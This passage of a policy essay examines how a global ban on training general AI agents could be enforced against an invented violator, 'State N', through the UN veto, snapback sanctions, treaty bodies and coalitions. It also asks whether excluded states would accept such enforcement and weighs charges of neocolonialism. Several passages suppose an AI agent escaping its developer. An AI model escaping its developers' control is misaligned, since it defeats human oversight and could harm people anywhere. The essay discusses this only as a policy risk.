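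Britain and France were more willing to accept common rules. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband planned to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared AI to atomic energy and said the international community now had to regulate it. France also argued that AI fell within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

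None of the five permanent members is known to have proposed a ban, let alone coercion to enforce one. China's position is closer to binding rules than that of the United States, but a framework that depends on broad consensus would give the largest powers something like a second veto. Britain and France could support a resolution on AI, but they could not stop any of the other three from vetoing it.

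The United States and China then made a small agreement of their own at the end of a three-day summit. They announced a channel for AI incidents and planned talks on AI for November, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel does not restrict training, but if an agent escaped, the government of the country where it was built could use the channel to tell the other government that it was not launching a cyberattack.

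On November 24, the Secretary-General asked the Council for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with "credible and independent oversight," according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He had made a similar request in September. The two leading powers have begun talking about accidents, but there is little sign that either would let other governments overrule it.

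### Asking the General Assembly

Governments have looked for ways around the veto almost since the UN began. When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Council could recommend military help only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet Union returned in August, and in November the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. Under it, if a veto prevents the Council from dealing with aggression, or with a situation that breaches or threatens the peace, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. Any nine Council members can call the session, and no veto applies.

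The procedure can be quick. Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine on February 25, 2022, and five days later the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. At that speed, the Assembly could vote on State N by day 66, with 84 days of training left.

But Russian troops stayed in Ukraine, because the General Assembly can only recommend measures, not order them. In 1962 the International Court of Justice confirmed that only the Security Council can require coercive action against a state. The Uniting for Peace resolution also mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A training run is at most a threat to the peace, so the resolution's wording would not support a recommendation to bomb State N.

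A recommendation to cut off trade would be more useful. In May 1951 the Assembly recommended an embargo on arms and strategic materials for China, whose troops were fighting UN forces in Korea, and many governments applied it. A similar vote against State N could persuade hesitant countries to refuse to supply it with chips and show that the concern extended beyond a few rivals. The sponsors would need the support of two-thirds of the members voting, or up to 129 countries.

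### Sanctions that return automatically

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a mechanism, known as snapback, designed to get around the veto. The Council lifted its sanctions on Iran in resolution 2231, but the negotiators feared that Russia or China would veto new ones if Iran cheated. Under snapback, if a party to the agreement reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and no other member could veto their return.

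France, Germany and Britain reported to the UN Security Council on August 28, 2025 that Iran had breached the 2015 nuclear deal. On September 19, a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four. The sanctions returned on schedule on September 27.

Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the three European governments had broken the agreement themselves and had not followed its dispute procedure. In October, Russia, China and Iran declared that resolution 2231 had expired. The device had overcome their votes but could not make them apply the sanctions, and China buys most of Iran's exported oil.

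Snapback also works only if the Council has already adopted sanctions that can be restored. Russia and China had voted for the original sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, but the Council has never adopted any against State N. An AI treaty would need a generic Council resolution, like those proposed for nuclear violations, with sanctions that stay suspended until someone reports a breach. A complaint on day 37 would then bring the sanctions into force on day 67, leaving 83 days to put pressure on State N's government.

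### Authority granted in advance

The Council could go further and authorize force before a violation, leaving someone else to decide when to use it. It did something similar in June 1993, when it voted, with Russia in favor, to let states use air power to support UN peacekeepers around six "safe areas" in Bosnia. In practice, NATO needed UN officials to agree to each strike, and they were reluctant for most of the next two years. Bosnian Serb forces captured the safe area of Srebrenica in July 1995. At the end of August, a UN general agreed to a large bombing campaign. Russia protested but could not withdraw the authorization on its own, because the United States, Britain and France could veto a resolution to end it.

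An AI resolution could use the same principle. The Council might authorize members to disable a computing cluster once two-thirds of a treaty body had confirmed a violation. State N's protector would then have no further Council vote to veto. Getting the protector to agree at the start would be difficult, particularly after Libya. Russia and China abstained on the 2011 resolution and later complained that NATO had used the mandate to overthrow the government. They would probably be more willing to grant advance authority for inspections and a temporary pause than for force.

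The Council should be careful about putting expiry dates on what it authorizes, because a permanent member can veto the renewal. From 2009, a panel of experts monitored how countries applied the UN sanctions on North Korea, under a mandate the Council had to renew every year. On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, with thirteen members in favor and China abstaining. The veto ended the panel's investigation of reports that Russia itself was buying North Korean weapons in violation of the sanctions.

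The sanctions themselves remained in force because they had no expiry date. Later that year, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, created a monitoring team outside the UN. The team can publish evidence, but Russia can dismiss it as the work of its opponents. Inspectors for an AI ban would be harder to remove if their mandate came from a treaty and did not need renewal by the Council, where any permanent member could veto it.

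### A bargain before the treaty begins

All these devices need the permanent members' cooperation at some point, so the best time to ask for it is before anyone knows who will break the ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permanent member gains 1 whenever a rule stops a non-ally's project and loses 3 whenever the rule is used against an ally. If *q* is the share of future violators that are its allies, its average gain per violator is (1 − *q*) − 3*q*, or 1 − 4*q*, so it should accept the rule if *q* is below one in four. After State N has been caught, *q* is 1 for its protector, which would lose 3 under the same rule.

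The permanent members could promise in the ban treaty not to veto certain measures. Abolishing the veto would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five would have to ratify. A promise would be easier to obtain, but a veto cast in breach of it would still block the resolution. The other parties could at least respond to the breach with countermeasures. More than 120 governments have signed a 2015 code of conduct against voting down credible action to stop mass atrocities. France and Britain signed it, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

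A better bargain might use the veto holder's influence over the ally it protects. In the 1970s, South Korea and Taiwan both explored building nuclear weapons, and the United States, which guaranteed their security, pressed them to stop. In 1976, South Korea canceled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan tried again in the 1980s, and American pressure ended that program in 1988. Neither case required a Security Council vote, and the threat of losing American protection was probably more persuasive than any UN sanction would have been.

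An AI treaty could give the protector a short period, perhaps fourteen days, to stop its ally's project and let international inspectors confirm that it had stopped. If the protector failed to do so, it would have to abstain in the Council. State N's protector would receive the evidence on day 37 and have until day 51. The protector would avoid a public defeat for its ally, and its rivals would avoid a confrontation with it. The arrangement would work badly if the protector was secretly using State N to run a project it could not run at home, so inspectors would need their own access rather than relying on the protector's word.

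### Three kinds of violator

What each source of authority can do depends heavily on whom it is supposed to restrain:

| Source of authority | State N, with a protector | A medium power without a protector | A permanent member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Can debate, but a veto blocks sanctions and force | Can order sanctions and authorize force with nine votes | Cannot act against it without its acquiescence |
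| Treaty body | Can publish evidence and refuse licenses for locked chips | The same, and the Council can act on its findings | Can find a violation if it is a party; penalties are weak if it makes its own chips |
| Coalition | Can refuse supplies and press the protector; force is unlawful without a valid claim of self-defence | Can refuse supplies while it waits for the Council | Can refuse supplies, but a coalition the violator leads cannot act by consensus |
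| One state alone | Can strike fast, but unlawfully, and the protector may fight | Can strike fast, but with little excuse for bypassing the Council | Can sabotage or attack, at the risk of nuclear war |

The Security Council route works as the Charter's drafters intended against only one of the three, the medium power. The sponsors still need nine votes and persuasive evidence, but they don't have to get around a veto. A coalition would have trouble explaining why it attacked such a country without first asking the Council.

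An ally with a veto does not always use it to protect a country. China is bound by treaty to defend North Korea, yet it voted for every round of UN sanctions over the country's nuclear and missile programs from 2006 to 2017. It feared a nuclear crisis on its border and wanted to keep the United States from acting alone. China and Russia did not veto new sanctions until May 2022, when relations among the permanent members were much worse. Persuading State N's protector that the agent endangers it too may therefore work better than trying to outvote it.

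No lawful measure can reliably force a permanent member to comply. Other countries can refuse to sell it chips or machinery, which might hurt China for some years but would hurt the United States less, because its companies design most of the chips. Bombing a permanent member's data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power. The remaining option is the kind of pressure the United States and the Soviet Union put on each other during the Cold War. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States refused to conclude a new agreement on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In 1989, the Soviet government admitted the breach and promised to dismantle the radar.

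That pressure succeeded without a vote or a strike, which is encouraging. But it took six years, and one unfinished radar didn't change the balance of power during that time. If the United States or China suspected the other of secretly training a prohibited agent, it would be more likely to resume its own training within weeks than to wait years for pressure to work. The threat of resumed training may deter both from cheating, but carrying it out would end the ban.

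### The case for keeping the veto

In 1945 the governments that sponsored the UN Charter defended the veto by arguing that the permanent members could not be expected to act on grave decisions they had not accepted. The League of Nations had lost Japan, Germany and Italy, and had expelled the Soviet Union. The veto gave the strongest states a reason to stay in the UN and ensured that it would never order its members to fight one of those states.

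In the Korean War, a Security Council vote gave military action legal authority but did not make the Soviet Union or China accept the outcome. The Council backed South Korea while the Soviet Union was absent. The Soviet Union then armed the other side and secretly sent pilots, and hundreds of thousands of Chinese soldiers fought UN forces. If the Council could authorize an attack on American or Chinese data centers over the owner's objection, the resulting war would be at least as dangerous, because both countries now have nuclear weapons.

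It is harder to show that the veto itself has kept the peace. The great powers have avoided a world war since 1945, but nuclear weapons may explain this better than the veto does. Many vetoes also had little to do with preventing a wider war. The veto that ended the North Korea panel made nobody safer, and an investigation of State N's chips would be very unlikely to provoke a nuclear war.

This suggests that the permanent members could keep the veto over military action but give it up over inspections, findings and short pauses. Gromyko accepted something close to this for inspectors in 1946. As supporters of a ban may object, a permanent member could still finish a catastrophic system in full view of other countries, but removing the veto over force would not give them a safe way to stop it.

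### What would settle the matter

The most informative test would be a draft agreement in which the United States and China accepted the findings of inspectors neither controlled. If both accepted this for their own data centers, the veto would matter mainly for third countries, and the two could settle most of those cases by restraining their allies. If either refused, even a well-designed procedure for voting on third-country violations would not address the largest danger, a violation by the United States or China.

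The incident channel could give governments earlier evidence. After the next escape by an American or Chinese agent, they could check whether the responsible government reported it before the victims did and whether it answered questions about the developer. The Council could also vote on a permanent technical panel for AI that could not impose penalties and would not need annual renewal. A permanent member that vetoed even this panel would be very unlikely to let others enforce a ban against it.

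## Whether states without a say would accept enforcement

If the five permanent members agreed on how to enforce a ban, the other 188 members of the UN would still have to decide whether to help, and the enforcers would need many of them. State N's neighbors might have to close their airspace, trading hubs might have to block resold chips, and banks in dozens of countries might have to freeze the developer's accounts. An excluded state, one that is subject to enforcement but has no real part in deciding on it, can refuse to help, or agree and then do very little.

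Governments can accept enforcement for different reasons. State N consented to the Security Council's powers when it joined the UN. A state that loses a vote may accept the result because it had a fair hearing and can appeal. Others may like the outcome. For example, hardly any government protested when Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor in 2007, although no international body had approved the attack.

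Supporters of a ban tend to justify enforcement by its outcome, since an agent that escaped its developer could harm people anywhere. But this argument persuades only governments that already believe in the danger. Governments that doubt it would have to judge enforcement by consent and procedure: whether they were consulted, could vote, and could appeal.

### Why approval by the Security Council matters

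The UN Charter gives the Security Council great powers but few means of using them. Hurd (2002) therefore concluded in *Legitimacy, Power, and the Symbolic Life of the UN Security Council* that the Council's power depends on how highly member states regard it.

*The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize* (Voeten 2005) explains the Council's influence without assuming that anyone admires it. Since at least the 1991 Gulf War, governments have acted as if failing to get Council approval for a war would harm them. Voeten argued that they want political reassurance about the consequences more than a legal or moral verdict, and that they can learn from a Council vote whether the major powers will tolerate a war or resist it. If he is right, a small state could join an embargo on State N after a vote without taking sides between great powers, even if it thought the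 Council unfair.

Governments do say that the Security Council is unfair. *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council* (Binder and Heupel 2015) coded 1,531 statements judging the Council in seven General Assembly debates between 1991 and 2009, and found that 73 percent were negative. About 65 percent of the criticism concerned procedure, especially secrecy and unequal participation, while 24 percent concerned poor results and 11 percent the Council's use of its legal powers. Governments with a seat on the Council criticized it less than others did, and those facing its sanctions or troops criticized it more.

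These figures probably exaggerate the discontent, because governments use such debates to complain. Some were also bidding for influence. Binder and Heupel found that non-democracies objected to the Council's procedures even more than democracies did. But 62 percent of the praise was also about procedure, mostly greater openness, so governments do seem to notice improvements. Only 3 of the 1,531 statements judged the Council by whether it restrains great powers, which is fewer than one might expect if Voeten is right. Diplomats may have good reasons not to discuss that in public.

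### What surveys have found

Most experiments test only whether people support a war more if an international body has approved it. For *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (2020), Busby, Kafura and colleagues asked 484 US foreign policy professionals in 2016 and 1,000 American adults in 2017 about seven possible American interventions. They randomly told some respondents that the United States would act alone and others that the Security Council had authorized the mission.

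The scenario closest to State N's case was using troops to stop Iran from obtaining nuclear weapons. Among current and former executive branch officials, 34 percent supported doing this alone and 70 percent supported it with Council approval. Among the public, 64 percent supported doing it alone and 66 percent with Council approval.

In *Social Cues*, Chu (2025) studied whose approval affects support for an intervention. Respondents in Japan and Egypt read about an American intervention in a humanitarian crisis, and the organizations endorsing it varied at random. The table gives the change in support in percentage points.

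| Respondents | Approval from | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| US public | Security Council | +6 |
| US foreign policy professionals | Security Council | +15 |
| US executive branch officials, current and former | Security Council | +24 |
| Japanese public | Security Council, with NATO opposed | +7 |
| Japanese public | NATO, with the Security Council opposed | +16 |
| Egyptian public | Arab League | Almost +6 |
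| Egyptian public | Security Council or NATO | No significant change |

The Egyptian result is the most relevant to excluded states, because Egyptians responded only to the organization that represents their own region. If people elsewhere do the same, approval by the African Union might persuade Africans more than a vote at the United Nations. Chu also asked 103 British members of parliament to choose between an intervention approved by NATO but not the Security Council and one approved by the Council but not NATO. Forty-seven percent preferred the first, and 21 percent preferred the second. A coalition may therefore look legitimate only to its own members.

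In two other experiments, unanimous Council approval raised Americans' support for a war by six to ten points compared with approval over dissent. The sponsors of the resolution against State N had eleven of fifteen votes, so even without a veto, approval would not have been unanimous.

Consent can itself raise support for an intervention. In *A Matter of Principle*, Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) asked 3,360 Americans to judge interventions to rescue a threatened minority in an invented country. Support rose when the minority wanted the intervention, even when respondents read that it would cost nothing. But that minority stood to gain from the intervention, whereas the people of State N would have the ban enforced against them.

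None of these experiments measured whether a government would accept enforcement that others had decided on. Most of the respondents were citizens of the country that would intervene, or of its allies. American officials responded to Council approval more strongly than the public did, so public surveys may understate the effect of approval on governments. But Busby and colleagues suggest that officials value approval partly because it spreads the burden of a war. A Kenyan or Indonesian official whose country would have to share that burden has less reason to welcome approval.

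Findings from NATO countries may also apply less well elsewhere. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes an experiment in six countries, including China, India and Brazil. People were more willing to send troops to help an invaded country if it was a formal ally, but the effect was weaker outside NATO.

### Who has a vote

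Each route gives a vote to different governments:

| Route | Who decides | Who has no vote | What State N can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | The members, or a board they elect | Non-parties; members in the minority can vote but lose | Submit its view |
| Security Council | Nine of fifteen members, if no permanent member objects | 178 of the UN's 193 members | Speak at the meeting |
| Coalition on the MIRI model | The United States and China | Everyone else | Answer questions |
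| One state alone | That state | Everyone else | Complain afterwards |

The treaty body gives a country that has joined the ban the most say, followed by the Council, the coalition and the single state. State N never joined, so it has no standing in the treaty body. It would put the Council first, because it is a UN member and can argue its case there.

Elected seats on the Security Council give countries only a limited say. The 188 countries without permanent seats compete for ten elected ones, each with a two-year term. If the seats rotated equally, each country would get one term about every 38 years. In practice, more than 50 countries have never had a seat.

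### Sanctions as a test

If acceptance depends on having a say, governments should cooperate more with UN sanctions than with those of a single state or group. Libya is the best comparison because it faced both kinds. In response to the Lockerbie bombing, the Security Council banned flights to and from Libya in 1992 and later froze some of its assets. According to *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (Hurd 2005), governments respected these sanctions fairly well at first, even those of Egypt and Iran. An observer at the time described earlier American sanctions on Libya as relatively ineffective.

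While European governments were applying the UN sanctions on Libya, the European Union in 1996 forbade its companies to comply with an American law that penalized foreign investment in Libyan and Iranian oil. The comparison is imperfect, because the UN sanctions did not restrict Libya's oil exports and therefore cost Europe less. The United States and Britain also pressed other governments to apply the UN sanctions, as Hurd notes.

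Support for the UN sanctions then weakened, even though the Council's authorization had not changed. Libya complained that the Council was punishing it before any trial and offered to hand the suspects to other international bodies. The Council reviewed the sanctions every four months, and Libya used each review to repeat its case. In June 1998, the Organization of African Unity declared that its members could ignore the flight ban from September. Several African governments then sent planes to Tripoli.

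That year the United States and Britain accepted a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law, a compromise they had earlier rejected. In Hurd's view, they feared that further defiance would damage the Council itself. State N could copy Libya's strategy by complaining that its accusers want to punish it before anyone has examined the evidence.

Other cases are mostly consistent with the Libyan one. In 2022, 141 governments demanded that Russia leave Ukraine, but only about 40 imposed sanctions, which the Council had not ordered. However, states do not always comply with sanctions the Council has approved. South Africa and Portugal openly defied the UN sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia, and the United States, which had voted for them, bought Rhodesian chrome for several years in the 1970s.

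A powerful state can also get compliance without acceptance. When the United States restored its own sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union again forbade its companies to comply. Total and Maersk left Iran anyway, because they could not afford to lose American business.

Having a say therefore seems to affect what governments volunteer to do more than what companies do under pressure. This favors a coalition of chip suppliers, which could deny State N new chips without persuading anyone. The coalition would still need governments willing to search freight for smuggled chips or close their airspace. There are too few cases to show how large the effect is, and none of them tests a treaty body's penalties.

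### Forums where most countries have a seat

Many governments now want a say in AI. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, complains in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that existing AI agreements are narrow, exclusive or lack any means of enforcement. Oweke hopes that UN bodies can prepare the ground for binding rules.

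The General Assembly appoints the 40 experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They assess evidence but cannot make rules or inspect data centers. In September 2026, the panel published an account of the attack on Hugging Face. It could assess published evidence about State N in the same way, but it could not establish what the developer's chips were doing.

Every country can attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that began in 2026. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists its subjects as safe development, the needs of developing countries, compatibility between national rules, and AI's social and economic effects. The meeting does not cover military AI, and the United States opposed the whole initiative. Many developing countries wanted states to shape the membership of the UN's scientific panel on AI, while many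 Western governments preferred independent experts chosen on merit. They would probably disagree in the same way about how to choose inspectors for a ban.

China promoted a third forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua reported in September 2026 that China's UN ambassador had called it the first intergovernmental organization for AI and invited more countries to join.

None of these bodies can authorize coercion. The panel and the Dialogue answer to the General Assembly, which can only make recommendations. Members of the Shanghai organization could agree on penalties for one another, but like any coalition, they could not make it lawful to attack a non-member. The forums could still help states accept enforcement. Governments could use the Dialogue to discuss a draft enforcement rule months before a vote, whereas in 2004 most countries saw the draft of resolution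 1540 only shortly before the Council adopted it.

### Giving more countries a say

The simplest reform would be to add more rotating seats. Binder and Heupel think even two years on the Council may create some loyalty to it, though governments that are already friendlier to the Council may also be more likely to win election. Enlarging the Council would require amending the Charter. As Diplomatic Courier's *The UN Legitimacy Series Part IV* explains, two-thirds of the General Assembly would have to approve the amendment, and two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members, would have to ratify it.

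Governments have enlarged the Security Council once, from eleven members to fifteen. Only one permanent member voted for the change in the General Assembly in 1963, but all five had ratified it by 1965. Decades of talks since then have added no seats. A new treaty body could avoid this problem by setting its own rules from the start.

Weighted voting is harder to design. If votes were weighted by computing power, the United States would probably have a majority by itself. Weighting by population would give India and China together more than a third of the votes. A double majority avoids both results by requiring separate majorities in two groups.

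The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has used such a rule since the early 1990s. Its parties can tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The new limits bind even the parties that voted against them. The parties also restrict trade in the chemicals with non-parties, and every UN member has now joined.

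This is an encouraging precedent for an AI ban, because it combined binding votes with pressure on outsiders. But industry had found substitutes for most of the chemicals, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the substitutes. It is unclear what could replace a general AI agent, or whether a government that wanted one would accept narrow tools instead.

A right to be heard would matter most to the target of enforcement. In 2001, a Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a sanctions list as an alleged supporter of al-Qaida, and governments froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In 2008, the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's order against him because he had been given no chance to defend himself. European governments then had to choose between obeying their court and the Council.

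The next year, the Council created an ombudsperson to hear complaints from people on the list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it within 60 days or a member refers it to the full Council. This gave people on the list a real chance of success even though they had no vote. An AI treaty could offer State N's developer a similar hearing, with a much shorter deadline.

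Ordinary courts would be too slow. Libya went to the International Court of Justice in 1992, and the Court took until 1998 to decide that it could hear the case. The parties withdrew it in 2003 without a final ruling. A specialized tribunal can be much faster. In 2000, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered France to release the *Camouco*, a Panamanian fishing vessel, in exchange for a bond. It ruled 21 days after Panama applied.

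### The case against wider voting

Supporters of a ban could reply that wider voting would take too long. In 2018, members of the OPCW took about four weeks to call a special session and vote on the power to identify chemical attackers. If the accuser presented its evidence against State N on day 37, a similar session would vote around day 65.

Violators may also have allies on the body who could help block enforcement. In the OPCW's vote to suspend Syria's rights, 35 votes against would have blocked the decision, and there were 15. A double majority makes blocking easier if one of the groups is small. For example, if it required the support of seven out of twelve countries with large AI industries, the United States or China could block enforcement against itself with only five allies.

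The best compromise is probably for all members to vote on the rules and a small board to apply them. They would decide the training limit, the penalties and the evidence required by double majority, before anyone broke the ban. The board could then order a pause within days, and a tribunal open to non-parties would hear any appeal. If the board ordered State N to pause on day 40 and State N appealed that day, a ruling as quick as the one on the *Camouco* would come on day 61. An appeal, like any later review, would be of little use after a military strike.

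A tribunal could decide quickly and fairly whether the developer had exceeded the limit, but that would not resolve State N's main complaint, which is that other countries have no right to set a limit for it.

### Asking the excluded governments

Researchers could learn much more by surveying officials from countries outside the Security Council, many of whom attend the Global Dialogue each year. They could randomly vary who had approved action against State N and whether the official's own government had been able to vote or appeal. They should then ask what that government would do, such as freezing assets or searching freight, as well as whether it would approve. If officials cared mainly that Washington and Beijing agreed, that would support Voeten's explanation, and a coalition of the two might need little consultation with other governments. If a vote or an appeal made a large difference,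 the coalition would have to share power with those governments to get their help.

Researchers could check such answers against how governments have acted on UN sanctions on Iran. They could compare how each government applied the sanctions before the Security Council lifted most of them in January 2016 with how it has applied them since their disputed return through snapback in 2025, allowing for changes in its trade with Iran. If many governments that once applied the sanctions no longer do, the dispute over procedure is a likely reason.

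## The charge of technological neocolonialism

A government could vote on the ban, get a fair hearing and still object to what the ban does. Suppose the United States and China let their companies build general AI agents for several years, and those agents come to write much of the two countries' software and speed up their research. The two governments then decide that the agents are too dangerous for anyone to build. Poorer countries, which have built none, are barred from building any. They may use narrow tools, but the best ones belong to American and Chinese companies and run on chips that the two governments can withhold. If a poorer country trains an agent anyway, the enforcers cut off its trade and may eventually bomb its data center.

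Critics could fairly ask how using coercion to enforce a global ban on general AI agents differs from imperialism. Better voting rules would not resolve their complaint, because it is about who benefits from the ban and who is deprived by it.

### What neocolonialism means

Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence from Britain in 1957, gave neocolonialism its classic definition in *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism* (1965). He described a state that has "all the outward trappings of international sovereignty" while outsiders direct its economy and therefore its policy. The outsiders rarely need troops. They can control the country's banking system, pay part of its government's costs or place officials where they can dictate policy. They may be the former colonial ruler, another state or a group of companies.

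Nkrumah accepted foreign investment if a country could fit it into its own plans. "The question is one of power," he wrote. He thought neocolonialism was worse than the old colonialism in one respect, because an imperial government had to justify itself to its own public, whereas those who exercised neocolonial control had "power without responsibility."

Lawyers in a school called Third World approaches to international law look for the same pattern in legal rules. Anghie, in *The Evolution of International Law* (2006), traces it to Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian. Vitoria accepted that the peoples of the Americas could reason, and concluded that the same natural law bound them and the Spaniards. That law gave everyone a right to travel and trade, but it helped Spain conquer the peoples of the Americas because only the Spaniards were crossing the ocean. If a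 local ruler kept them out, Vitoria counted this as an act of war, which Spain could answer in self-defence.

Historians have disputed this way of using old texts. Orford (2012) explains in *The Past as Law or History* that historians of one school want to keep a concept in its own time and place, while lawyers ask how it moves across time. The historians' objection is reasonable, because an argument for conquest in the 1530s cannot show that a limit on AI training is colonial. Still, Anghie's example suggests looking for a rule that applies equally to both sides but burdens one much more than the other.

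### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Graham, 1998) reports that the treaty's parties agreed there should be no nuclear-weapon states beyond the five that had tested before 1967. All other parties had to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

They got two promises in return. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, with consideration for developing countries. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Neither article sets an amount or a date. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that states must also bring the disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, but all five still have their weapons. The world's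 stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, almost entirely through American and Russian cuts. The last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026.

India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). During the negotiations it claimed a right to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The United States offered to supply the explosions as a commercial service instead, which India dismissed as "atomic apartheid," according to *NPT@50*, a history from the Indian defence institute IDSA. After India tested weapons in May 1998, the prime minister's adviser Jaswant Singh revived the comparison in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), complaining that the nuclear powers showed no sign of moving decisively toward disarmament. According to an abstract of the article, he called the old regime discriminatory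 because it ratified the five nuclear powers' weapons while preaching disarmament to everyone else, and he asked why deterrence should work in the West but not in India.

Singh was right about the inequality, but that did not justify an Indian bomb. A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian mocked the idea of an "anti-imperialist" bomb and recalled that India itself had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent." India's 1974 test of a "peaceful" device also supported the American argument that nobody can separate a peaceful nuclear explosive from a weapon. And India lost little by going without peaceful nuclear explosions, since the United States ended its own program in 1977 without finding a commercial use for them. General AI agents already do paid work, so a country that forgoes them gives up more.

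India's conduct under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons for everyone, suggests that the inequality did matter to it. India ratified the convention in 1996, declared a stockpile, and destroyed it under international inspection by 2009. This is only modest evidence, because chemical weapons were never central to India's security.

### What governments say about AI

Many governments already talk about AI in colonial terms, although the statements quoted here were not about a ban. At the Security Council in September 2025, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism, particularly in Africa," the United Nations reported. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. By those figures, Africa has about a twentieth as much capacity per person as the rest of the world. He added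 that Africa would not be a "lab rat" for the technology.

A year later, the prime minister of the Bahamas warned the General Assembly of "colonisation by data," which "does not arrive with ships and flags," according to IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026). He called data the newest raw material in the global economy and argued that digital platforms could take information from developing societies. His remark about flags resembles Nkrumah's 1965 chapter *The mechanisms of neo-colonialism*, in which imperialism "dispenses with its flags" and carries on by other means. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. Tonga objected that others might build products from Pacific data and traditional knowledge and return little to the islands. In Democracy Now!'s *Colonial AI* (2026), Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who works on AI strategy with the African Union,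 compared what he sees in AI to colonial control of resources, knowledge and the terms of exchange.

China and Russia make similar complaints on behalf of developing countries. In December 2024, China's ambassador Fu Cong said that AI should not be divided up among a small group and that "discriminatory barriers" violated developing countries' right to use it, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). In September 2026, he told the Security Council that exclusive "small circles" were harming the development of small and medium-sized countries, and that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, Xinhua reported. Russia's deputy ambassador said at the same meeting that the Council would hardly hear the Global South because Africa, Asia and Latin America have so few seats. According to RAPSI, he also accused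 Western governments of holding closed summits on military AI without most developing countries.

China and Russia have their own interests here, since American export controls limit China's supply of chips and Western sanctions limit Russia's. The MIRI draft would also put China in an awkward position, because China would be leading the most exclusive group.

The smaller countries mostly want more international control of AI. Panama called for a global regulatory framework that ensures equal access. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that Africa had suffered "in the wake of every critical invention," from the technology of the slave trade to gunpowder. He concluded that global rules should limit the power of a few countries and companies. A government that reasons this way could well support a ban that restrained the companies and oppose one that left it without useful tools. Taking part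 in the discussion may not be enough to get a ban of the first kind. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, points out that participation can be formally broad while control over infrastructure and agendas stays concentrated.

### How far the charge fits the ban

The ban would avoid the main inequality in the nuclear treaty, because the United States and China would have to stop too. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, along with losses to industry and financial markets. The enforcers would give up more income than anyone else, whereas in Nkrumah's account the powerful state profits from its control.

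A training limit would also make it cheaper to compete. Many poor countries could afford the $5 million worth of chips needed for the largest run that the MIRI draft permits, but hardly any could afford the clusters used to train today's leading models.

The enforcers would still keep some important advantages. The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about four and five times as much computation to train as the draft would allow for new models. Anyone can download those two, so a company in Nairobi could keep using them, but it could not train their equal. American companies would keep control of the stronger models they do not offer for download. A ban on agents as such would be fairer in this respect, because it would also end the use of existing agents.

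Exceptions could widen the gap. Scher and colleagues want explicit exceptions for application-specific AI such as self-driving cars, and the United States and China would choose the head of the body that grants them. If most exceptions went to American and Chinese companies, those companies would lawfully build the best narrow tools and sell them to everyone else. The halt might last for decades, and one suggested condition for lifting it is a globally monitored AI development project. The countries that hosted the project would probably get access to its results first.

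The refusal of chips fits Nkrumah's definition best. The earlier version of the draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, lets only parties own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. It denies them to non-parties "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth." A state that stayed out would therefore lose access to hardware it might want for hospitals or weather forecasts. Nkrumah saw one comfort for dependent states: rivalry between great powers let them change masters. A country that cannot buy Nvidia's chips today can ask for Chinese ones, but it would have nobody else to ask if Washington and Beijing controlled the supply together. Joint control would make the coalition effective, and it is also the best evidence for the charge of neocolonialism.

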